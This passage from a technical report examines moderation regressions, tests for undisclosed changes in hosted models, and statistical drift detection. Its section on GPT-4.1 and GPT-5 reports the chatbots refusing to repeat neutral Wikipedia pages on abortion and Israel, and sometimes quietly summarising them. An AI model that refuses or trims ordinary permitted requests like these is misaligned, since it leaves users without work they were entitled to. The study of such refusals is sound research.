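Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly that function's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles down if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. If they react too strongly, or if the error function lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may go back and forth forever, as the spam filter does.

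Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. A team whose classifier stops changing between retrainings might wrongly take this as a sign that the classifier is working well.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to LLM-based classifiers, because the error functions of neural networks generally lack the curvature it requires. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but spammers remember what worked. Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on real credit records with simulated applicants, who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. The researchers chose how strongly the applicants reacted, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly users of a real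 platform respond to its moderation.

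## Documented regressions in moderation systems

When a platform's moderation decisions start to look strange, outsiders usually can't see the cause. It may be a changed classifier, a bug in the software that acts on the classifier's outputs, a new policy, or a constant error rate that people have only just noticed. A few public cases include enough detail to distinguish some of these causes.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | How long | Measured effect | What the evidence supports |
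|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, 2020 to 2023 | The model behind a toxicity score | Researchers who rescored old text | At some point in about 29 months | 46% fewer toxic prompts in one dataset | Judge drift, possibly for the better |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint, 2025 | Nothing between announced updates | Researchers running weekly tests | One summer | 2.4% of Wikipedia pages flagged | A steady flag rate |
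| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refusals, 2025 | Unknown | The same researchers | Weeks, with no known end | Two to four more pages refused per topic | Probable drift on abortion, unclear on Israel |
| Discord bans, 2026 | Software that acts on flags | Users | May to early July | About 8,400 accounts | A software fault |
| Meta account bans, 2026 | Language models took over much of the review work | Users and journalists | March onwards | No published error rate | No single cause |
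| Meta's election-season restrictions, 2026 | Disputed | Campaigns and organisers | 90 minutes in one case, unclear in others | No published error rate | Admitted errors, mixed with court orders |

### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Researchers have often used it to measure how toxic a language model's output is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore text from earlier studies. The text was identical, so any difference in scores had to come from the service.

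The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored it before September 2020 and counted scores above 0.5 as toxic.

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
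| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts classified as toxic fell by 46% (the paper reports 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The service's other scores also changed, "threat" the most and "flirtation" the least.

These figures probably overstate how much the service changed for ordinary text. The dataset's creators picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. If most web text scores low, filling the top quarter meant collecting unusually high-scoring sentences, including many that the old version had overrated. A new version that made different mistakes would lower many of those scores even if it was no more accurate overall.

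Pozzobon and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't test whether the new scores were better. The 20 largest changes look like corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and one beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases went to text with slurs or swear words, some in unusual compounds that the old version had apparently missed. Smaller changes may not all be corrections. Prompts that became non-toxic often contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". The new version may have stopped penalising harmless mentions of these words, or started to miss some attacks.

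The change also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark released in November 2022, didn't rescore a model's outputs after adding the model. By April 2023, its toxicity table therefore mixed scores from different versions of the API. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. At least 11 models therefore moved only because others did. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

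Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. A paper published only a few months before the rescoring gave the UDDIA method an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. Rescoring lowered this to 23.6%. The paper had taken the results for competing methods from a 2021 paper. When the same version of the scoring tool was used for all outputs, UDDIA compared less favorably with those methods than it had in the paper, presumably because the original comparison used newer scores for UDDIA and older ones for the others.

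Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large differences in scores. The API's maintainers post some changes to a mailing group, but have told users that they can't announce every update and that scores may change without notice. Scores from only two dates can't show whether the change happened all at once or in many small steps.

The service also doesn't let users call earlier versions, so the only way to compare old and new results is to rescore everything with the current version. If the provider shuts down such a service, rescoring becomes impossible, and no one can score new models for comparison with the published results.

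### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Catching a change soon after it happens requires repeating the same test on a schedule. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman to do this (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and froze the text of each page. In the summer of 2025, they began sending the pages every week to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free classifier service. About every two weeks, they also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and counted how often the models refused.

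The endpoint is a safety classifier, while a refusal is a chatbot's own failure to do what the user asked. A change in the endpoint's classifications therefore doesn't imply a change in the chatbots' refusals, or vice versa.

| | Pages flagged or refused | Pages with inconsistent results over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
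| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Dai and colleagues report that the endpoint stayed constant between publicly available updates, but they also list 92 pages (the 2.9% in the table) whose verdicts differed between collection dates. They don't explain the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is that their data include results from an older version of the endpoint, which they date to July 2024, and that the verdicts on these pages changed when the version did.

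Dai and colleagues found that the endpoint applied the "violence" category broadly, and that this category accounted for 81.5% of its flags. It flagged a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and pages about police dramas. They consider this too strict, because OpenAI has said that neutral descriptions of violence in context are acceptable. If they are right, this was a fault but not a regression, because the rate of false alarms on encyclopedia text was steady.

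### Refusals by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek

The drop from 3.9% to 1.2% fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models. But Dai and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, and GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or left out passages instead of repeating the page. Part of the drop may therefore come from a change in how the model declines.

The method also changed during the study. In the first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages and gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of them. From 15 August, Dai and colleagues shortened such pages to 19,000 characters and tried again, which turned some refusals into answers. GPT-4.1's overall refusal rates before and after that date are therefore not fully comparable.

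Two unannounced changes stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly stable. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the Israel increase probably amounts to four pages. The GPT-5 increase was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

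To allow for run-to-run noise, Dai and colleagues reran several prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times, though this page had only recently begun to trigger refusals. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included as a control. The model's behaviour on "Abortion" probably did change, because if it had always refused the page at this rate, an earlier run would have had only a 12% chance of not counting as a refusal, and two in a row about 1.4%.

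The same exercise shows that single runs can be misleading. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the scheduled tests, but it refused it in 75 of the 100 reruns. Dai and colleagues don't report similar reruns for the Israel pages, so that increase is less certain. They also picked these two examples from 52 categories and several models, and some large jumps will occur by chance among so many comparisons.

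The reasons for the changes are unknown. Dai and colleagues note that one coincided with news about a ceasefire in Gaza and the other with a Texas bill on abortion medication, but they call any link speculative. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect. The team ran each prompt only once per round because of the cost. A round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and repeating every prompt to measure noise could have multiplied that by a hundred.

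### Discord's wrongful bans

In early July 2026, users of the chat platform Discord reported losing their accounts after posting pictures of chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventories. An image classifier appeared to have suddenly begun mistaking grids for prohibited material. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgment to 7 July.

In *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, the forum user donn (2026) reposted Discord's explanation. The company said it compares uploads with known harmful material and expects some false matches because it looks for similar images. A staff member reviews each match, and the system should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. A bug made it ban the account instead and kept the ban in place even after the reviewer cleared the account.

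About 8,200 accounts lost access this way between May and the end of the week before the announcement, and another 200 did over the following weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's chief technology officer, who put the earlier group at about 8,000 and linked only the 200 weekend bans to grid-like images. The earlier bans involved other harmless images. Discord said it had restored every account, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions that users disputed this in a note added to Discord's post on X.

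This was a software fault in the step after the verdict. In the earlier notation, f could have stayed the same, because the bug changed only what happened to people whose uploads f had flagged. Discord has not published its rate of false matches over time, so outsiders can't rule out that the matching also got worse. But there is no sign of this in the statement, and a constant rate of false matches would be enough to produce all of these bans.

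The 200 bans that weekend drew attention because they followed a pattern that users could recognise and test. The number was no higher than average, since 8,200 bans spread evenly from the start of May come to about 260 every two days. Before that weekend, thousands of people had lost accounts for unrelated pictures and had no way to see that they shared a problem.

Discord's reviewers had cleared the affected accounts, so the company would have found this fault by counting accounts that were cleared but still banned. That number should always be close to zero. No measurement of the classifier itself would have revealed the fault.

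### Meta's account bans

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of all review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in the Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

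Complaints about wrongful bans grew over the same period. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and for human review of appeals.

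Meta said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, although the timing suggests that the new models caused the bans. If Meta is right, these cases are not evidence about the new models' accuracy and may reflect errors that the older tools had been making for years. One of the banned users, Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier could have been right about the content even though Rodney was innocent.

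A constant error rate can also produce a steady supply of stories about wrongful enforcement. A platform that takes 10 million enforcement actions a month with a 1% error rate will make 100,000 mistakes every month, even without drift.

Later in the year, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the push towards automation was causing mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) summarises the newspaper's report of 25 November. The employees said that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed acceptable posts. These accounts are first-hand, but they include no error rates from before and after the change.

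The same report includes figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship. The group documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is hard to interpret because the group may have become better known or looked harder, and the report doesn't show how many of the incidents involved AI. Some of the 657 will also predate Meta's announcement in March.

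### Restrictions during the 2026 elections

In October 2026, Meta restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States shortly before elections. Wallace describes the main cases and one involving a Senate candidate in Florida, and reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

On 17 October, a day of protests and early-voting events, Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. A Meta vice president first attributed this to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said that security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool to read profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a classifier misjudging what the coalition wrote. If the first explanation was right, the cause was a change in inputs, because a real organisation may post as often as a spammer on a day of protest.

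In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was restricting its reach in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors had differed between the candidates and that this weakened Meta's explanation. On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat both equally. Meta later listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted one of the campaigns' advertising accounts. When Wallace's article appeared on 3 November, the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

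Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, criticised its handling of both cases. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the board thought that existing safeguards should have caught the No Kings error. It also asked why the account wasn't in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review. Meta had acted against advertising accounts linked to Lula under its fraud rules, and the board said it should have referred that action to specialist reviewers. These criticisms of Meta's safeguards apply whether or not the underlying classifiers had changed.

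Meta told the Guardian that it had carried out most of the Brazilian takedowns to comply with court orders or electoral rules. An outside count of takedowns would include these along with any mistakes.

### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes than humans

Meta defends its newer systems mainly by comparing them with humans. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's statement that these systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Meta has not published the data, the number of items tested, the languages covered or the humans' error rate.

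An AI with a lower error rate than human reviewers can still make more errors if it removes more posts. For example, if humans get 10 of every 100 removals wrong and the AI gets 8.7 wrong (13% fewer), the AI makes more wrongful removals in total once it removes over about 15% more posts than the humans did. This is consistent with the employees' complaint that faster systems make mistakes at a larger scale. An average error rate can also hide poor performance in one language, as in the earlier Portuguese example.

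The comparison can't show whether the systems have drifted, because it measures AI against people rather than against the same AI a few months earlier. Meta's spokespeople gave the same two figures in July and November, and in November they said the figures came from the "latest tests". Either performance had hardly changed in four months, or the company was repeating an old result.

### What platforms' error and appeals data can show

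Official statistics arrive late. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contains enforcement figures for the second half of 2025, so it can't show any effect of systems announced in March 2026. Because there is only one set of figures for each half-year, a fault like Discord's could begin and end within one period and appear only as a slightly higher total.

The figures also combine the effects of drift and deliberate choices. According to TechRound, Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 showed bullying on Facebook rising from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rising to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the second increase to adjusting its filters to reduce wrongful removals. The company had chosen to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, so the increase alone does not show that the classifier was failing.

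Appeals data arrive faster and can reveal a sudden surge in wrongful removals. But the overturn rate, the share of appeals that users win, depends on who appeals and who decides. Suppose that in each of two periods, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. In each period, 500 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 900 users whose posts broke the rules.

| | Human reviewers decide | An AI system decides |
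|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Wrongful removals reversed | 450 | 200 |
| Overturn rate | 32% | 14% |

A change in the appeals process alone could more than halve the overturn rate, making the classifier appear to have improved. This is a realistic possibility at Meta, which, according to Constantin, planned to give AI more power over both original decisions and appeals. If similar models make both decisions, they may share blind spots, and appeals will then confirm many of the mistakes they should correct.

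Appeals and complaints also affect which regressions become public. The Discord and Meta cases all began with people who knew they had lost something. Missed violations rarely lead to appeals, so the shortage of public cases of falling recall is only weak evidence that such regressions are rare.

Companies can make changes in error rates easier to interpret by announcing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* warned that the model's new safety classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described retraining another classifier to block fewer harmless biology questions. Users who saw the number of blocked requests change could then connect it with a deliberate update. Without error rates from before and after each update, though, they couldn't tell whether the update had done only what Anthropic intended.

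## Tests for undisclosed changes in a hosted model

Providers of hosted models don't announce every change, and their customers can't inspect the weights. But a customer can keep sending the same query, which engineers call a canary, and check whether the answers change.

### What a version name guarantees

Some model names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a different model. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". It says an alias such as gemini-flash-latest switches to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in its API without renaming it.

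Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is the name of a single fixed version. Anthropic doesn't change the weights behind a fixed name, so pinning a version removes the largest source of change. Anthropic may still change the software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

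### Why identical requests return different results

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should return identical answers.

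Identical requests to a hosted model often return different answers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) gives an example with five requests for a short news item about Mars. All five used temperature 0 and the same seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, and all five returned the same "system fingerprint", OpenAI's identifier for the weights, infrastructure and settings in use. The five answers still included four different texts.

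The main cause, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is rounding combined with changing server load. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Working from left to right, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 comes to 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions inside the model. The token probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

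So one changed answer proves little. A test has to collect several answers from each of two periods and check whether the answers differ more between the periods than within each one.

### From repeated benchmarks to comparing text

The first studies repeated tests with known answers. For *Did the Model Change?* (2021; conference version 2022), Chen, Cai and colleagues sent the same labelled data in spring 2020 and spring 2021 to commercial services that recognise speech, identify emotions in faces, or classify reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes for the better. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it more often transcribed "four" as "five".

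*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June GPT-4 classified almost 99% of all the numbers as composite. It therefore got nearly every composite number right and nearly every prime wrong, so its accuracy would have been very different with a different mix. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behavior but isn't evidence of an undisclosed update.

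Model Equality Testing needs no correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model. The reference set can come from published weights or, for a closed model, from the same API at an earlier date. The test compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

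distance = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the new set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If the model is the same, answers match across the two sets about as often as within each set, and the distance is close to 0. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a watermark to the text.

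Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of these, 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the published Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up if a team repeats it every hour.

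### Log-probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by requesting only one token at a time. Their method works with APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These can reveal a small shift in probability even when the chosen token stays the same.

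1. **Send one short prompt**, such as the letter "x", and request a single token. Record the log probabilities, which usually cover the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. **Repeat this N times in each period.** If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value in that list.
3. **Average the log probabilities** of each token within each period.
4. **Calculate the average gap**, S, between the two periods.
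5. **Run a permutation test.** Pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. After many random splits, the p-value is the share in which S was at least as large as the real one.

The statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods, and n is the number of different tokens seen. Suppose only two tokens appear. The first moves from −0.20 to −0.26 and the second from −1.80 to −1.62, so S = (0.06 + 0.18)/2 = 0.12. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a gap that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

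Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, which they made by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights. AUC here is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. The AUC was 0.915 for log-probability tracking, 0.878 for repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. All three had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes to a model than ordinary fine-tuning.

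The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing. These prices cover one answer per prompt per hour, so a team paying $0.14 would need ten hours to collect the ten new responses that each test in the experiment used.

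### Suspected changes on live endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. An hourly test with the usual 5% threshold would raise about one false alarm a day on each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it and flagged a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

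The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. They had no ground truth, so they couldn't tell how many of these were real model changes or how many changes the rule missed. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

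The figure of 34 out of 37 partly reflects the choice of endpoints, since OpenAI and xAI ran only 33 of the 189 monitored. But those two companies' endpoints also changed less often, with one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring, compared with about 1.1 per endpoint-year for the others.

The alarm rule compares neighbouring days, so it could miss a provider's gradual switch to a new model, just as week-on-week comparisons miss a slow fall in recall. Comparing recent responses with a fixed set from launch would help detect such a switch.

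### Border Input tracking

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes without them. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable first output token.

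A border input is sensitive because temperature magnifies small differences between tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, and that the model gives them raw scores z₁ and z₂. At temperature T, the probability of the first token is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

If the scores are tied, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises z₁ by 0.01, p₁ becomes 50.25% at temperature 1, and a tester would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, p₁ becomes 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. At that temperature, an ordinary prompt, where the first token leads by 2, would return that token both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature approaches 0, a small change becomes ever easier to detect if the top tokens are tied and ever harder if one token leads.

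Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and varying server load make near-ties behave like ties. To find near-ties, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer as border inputs. If a prompt's answers are evenly split between two tokens, three tries have a 75% chance of producing both. They then sampled each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.

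A later check sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the mix of output tokens has moved. Three answers to one input are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that splits 50:50 between two tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is only about 0.1%.

In experiments on nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 for the same cost, even at temperature 0, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

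The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A team that used this endpoint for a judge and didn't read the changelog would not have known that the model behind its judge had changed. Two other changes may have been similar redirections, and the rest have no confirmed explanation.

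Border inputs for one model are of little use for another, so the team has to search for new ones after a change.

### Choosing between the three methods

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | Border Input tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Text of the answers | Log probabilities of the first token | First token only |
| New answers per test | About 250 | 10 | 15 |
| Yearly cost of hourly sampling | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
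| AUC on small changes | 0.670 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Live results | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from published weights | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints | 8 suspected changes on 53 endpoints |

The last two methods differ in cost mostly because the $2.20 covers all 15 answers every hour, while the $0.14 covers one. The AUC of 0.90 comes from a different set of models and alterations than the other two figures.

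Model Equality Testing looks weak here because many of the alterations were very small. For most pairs of models, it detected a complete swap every time, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models. It can also use a team's real judge prompts and compare full answers, including the reasoning. A team could sensibly run one of the cheap tests every hour and Model Equality Testing after an alarm.

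### Checking which model is answering

A reseller can also save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one a team is buying. A canary for detecting this should produce different results when the model changes, but not under harmless variation such as a new system prompt. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial services and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

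Diversion is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If 5% of requests go to another model, there is a 46% chance that 15 canary queries will all reach the usual model. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model, because legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of traffic that is diverted.

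### What these tests miss

None of these tests can show whether a judge's verdicts have changed. A model may continue the letter "x" differently after a hardware upgrade and still grade every essay as before. Even differences in full answers only roughly predict differences in quality. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on coding problems, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. After an alarm, the team still needs to rescore human-labelled anchors with the judge.

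A hosted model can also change without triggering an alarm. If a provider changes a safety classifier that blocks certain requests, a harmless one-letter prompt will probably get the same response as before. First-token tests can miss a setting that shortens answers, which could matter for a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. No test of the model's output can detect a fault in the code that acts on that output, such as the Discord bug that banned users whom reviewers had cleared.

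A provider could also evade the tests by recognising the canary and treating it differently, for example by sending it to the old model or returning a stored answer. A single "x" every hour is easy to recognise. Real judge prompts make better canaries in this respect because a provider would find them hard to distinguish from the team's normal traffic. Chauvin and colleagues argue that evasion would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that its discovery would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can also make the tests more expensive unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which blocked one-token requests on OpenRouter.

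## Tests for drift when some human labels arrive

A canary can show that a hosted model has changed, but a team needs labels to tell whether a judge has become less accurate. If reviewers label some items after the judge has ruled on them, the team can record a 1 for each item the judge got wrong and a 0 for each it got right. The team then has to decide when the 1s have become too frequent. Machine-learning practitioners have borrowed several tests for this from statistics, including some originally designed for factory quality control.

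A stream that records overall agreement with humans can hide a drop in recall. In the earlier example, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.70, but overall agreement fell by less than a percentage point. A team that cares about missed violations should therefore run one test on truly violating items only, coding each miss as 1, and another on acceptable items.

### Why a daily 5% test raises false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. If the team runs it every day on fresh labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The chance grows more slowly if the team tests all labels collected so far, instead of only each day's, because successive tests share most of their data. It is still about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the team never stops testing.

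In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams whose average never changed and allowed a 10% chance of error. The error rate of an ordinary confidence bound stayed within that limit when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded it when they rechecked as data arrived. In Li's comparison on judge scores, a repeated test of this kind raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

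A team can restore the guarantee by dividing the permitted error among all its tests, giving later tests ever smaller shares. But this makes real changes harder to detect. In the same simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser at every sample size than a bound designed for continuous checking.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up excess errors:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + x(t) − k)

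Here x(t) is the latest 0 or 1, and k is an error rate between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. The team raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h, then resets g to 0. An error adds 1 − k and a correct verdict subtracts k, so g tends to return to zero while the error rate is below k and to climb once the rate is above k. Because g can't go below zero, a long period with few errors doesn't offset later errors.

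*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that when the distributions before and after a change are known, a form of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given frequency of false alarms. A team monitoring a judge rarely knows the distribution after the change, so it has to guess k and h. A poor guess can delay detection considerably when drift is slow. If k is 15% and the error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over 40 weeks, g does not tend to rise during the first 20 weeks.

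The Page–Hinkley test uses the same 0s and 1s but replaces k with the running average of all results so far, x̄(t), plus a tolerance δ:

m(t) = m(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − δ

The alarm sounds when m rises more than a set amount above its lowest value so far. Because the test uses a running average, the team doesn't need to know the judge's normal error rate, but that average also includes results from after the drift began. If the error rate starts at 10% and rises by half a point a month, it reaches 22% after two years. By then the running average is 16%, so the test measures a gap of 6 points instead of 12.

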